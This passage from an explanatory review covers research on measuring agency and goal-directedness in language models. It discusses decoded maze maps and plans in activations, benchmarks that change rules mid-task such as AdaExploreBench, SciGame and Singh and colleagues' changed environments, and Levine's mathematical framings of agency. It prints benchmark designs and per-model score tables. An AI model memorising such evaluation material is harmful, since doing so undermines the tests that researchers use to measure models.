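| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (single routes) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over maze sizes, 57.9% of the mistaken moves would have been best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that false beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

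There are reasons to be cautious about this. In open spaces, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit a slightly wrong map. In mazes with single routes, a map that gave random directions would fit roughly a quarter of mistakes, which is not far below 37.4%. The real map also fits more of the model's moves overall than the decoded one does (86.9% against 82.5%). The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this is partly because more moves then counted as correct.

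Activations also carried information about the model's plans. A decoder correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, but it did worse on sequences this long after reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the activations away from the layout and towards the next step.

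The researchers had much less success when they tried to change the model's behaviour by swapping in activations from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. Swaps worked only when they covered every layer at once, either at the symbols for the maze or just before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the classifiers had read the map had no effect. The study therefore shows that the activations contain a rough map and a plan, but not that the model uses the particular patterns the classifiers found.

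### Changing the rules

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests testing such changes separately. A tester could change a game's layout while keeping its rules, then remap the controls without changing the task, then change the legal moves or the objective in the same scene. Remapping the controls comes closest to the adaptation test, because an agent should then press different buttons to reach the same end.

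*AdaExploreBench* changes how an action's payoff depends on the situation. In fields such as finance and healthcare, a model sees a case described by several numbers and chooses one of four actions, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and whether they call for stronger or weaker action. The model can invent cases and see what each action would earn. At some point, without warning, one relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction. The benchmark scores choices on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best possible choices get 100. It also scores how accurately the model identifies what changed. These are the results for the four best of the eight models:

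| Model | Score for choices | Score for identifying the change | Invented cases per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 |

Six models did clearly better than chance before the change. They lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, then partly recovered, ending between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. The recovery is evidence for an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, from the payoff rule to the policy.

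The benchmark also shows that giving a system the chance to discover a change may not be enough. When the researchers forced models to investigate more, the average number of invented cases rose from 34 to 54, but the score for choices fell by 2 points. Letting the models keep a record of earlier cases and their results raised that score by 9.4 points. The models seem to have learned reasonably well from good evidence but made poor choices about what to investigate. In 36.3% of the episodes where the researchers could compare a model's descriptions of the rule from before and after the change, the descriptions were the same.

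The benchmark does not test the action cut, because the choice of action affects the payoff in every condition. A model that kept changing its choices when they did not affect the payoff would be following the rule out of habit.

Singh and colleagues keep the goal fixed and change the means of reaching it. Although they built the changes around GPT-5.5's solutions, models ran into the changed part of the environment in over 90% of attempts. This matters because a change fairly tests adaptation only if it affects the actions a system would otherwise take.

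More reasoning helped some models adapt. GPT-5.4-mini's success in the changed environments rose from 41.5% with low reasoning effort to 61.9% with high effort, while Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort. Singh and colleagues also had a small model label the purpose of each action, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. These labels raised the success of a model already trained on changed jobs from 29.5% to 32.6% in the changed environments, and including them in training raised it to 37.9%.

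These results are good evidence that a model's policy responds to the mechanisms behind its means. But they don't show what the model would do if success stopped mattering, because the criterion for success never changes. An outcome cut would require a version of the task in which, for example, the file the model has to produce no longer serves any purpose. A model whose goal was only the file's later use would then stop working around obstacles, while one whose goal was to complete the task would continue.

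In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven language models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations under pairs of prompts that differed only in what success would lead to, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who could not see the promised outcomes then compared the two pieces of work. A model that worked for the sake of such outcomes should have done better work for the one it preferred. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. However, the models may not have believed that an essay would save lives, or may already have been doing their best in both cases. The experiment also did not change what the model's actions do within the task.

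Some experiments test only whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules. In *SciGame* (2026), language models try to discover scientific laws, some real and some invented to contradict the real ones. Given four preset observations, the models solved an average of 58.6% of one set of problems with real laws, but no model solved any of the corresponding problems with invented laws. *SciGame* suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting new ones, although a model can also recall a real law from training and so needs less evidence for it. On another set of invented laws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could choose its own experiments, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. The adaptation test assumes that a model can detect a changed mechanism. These experiments test that ability, but not whether the model would use what it learned to pursue a goal.

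### Measuring agency before defining it

In September 2026, mathematicians were still looking for an agreed definition of agency. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, which invites other mathematicians to work on the subject, describes agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves ahead, and a person can choose goals and pursue them for years. Levine asks what increases along this scale and, "pending a definition", suggests measuring an AI system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. For software tasks, the time horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. It measures how much a system can get done but, as Levine notes, leaves "goal" and "belief" undefined.

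Levine sets out two mathematical traditions that might supply a definition. One treats an agent as a system that maximises expected utility. The other, from theoretical neuroscience, treats it as a system that makes its predictions come true. Its goal is a probability distribution $g$ over what it would like to observe, and it chooses the policy that minimises

$$\mathcal F(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

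where $x_t$ is what it observes at time $t$ and $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is large if the system expects observations that are unlikely under its goal. Minimising this sum alone is the same as maximising a utility of $\log g(x_t)$ at each step. The second sum is the amount of information that the system expects its observations to give it about the hidden state.

A utility maximiser measures a block again only if the result might help it build a better tower, whereas a predictive agent also values the information itself. A language model that stops measuring too early therefore falls short by both standards, but for different reasons.

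Levine also discusses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an observer can recover an agent's causal model from its choices. The theorem avoids the awareness problem by assuming someone tells the agent about every change. It also assumes the observer knows the agent's exact probability of choosing each action, but a real experimenter sees only one choice at a time.

Levine lists the number of such choices an observer would need as an open problem. If a model picks the better of two options 60% of the time, an observer needs about 100 choices to be 97% sure which option it favours. Finding the point where its preference switches takes a series of these comparisons, and the observer has to find many such points to recover the whole causal model.
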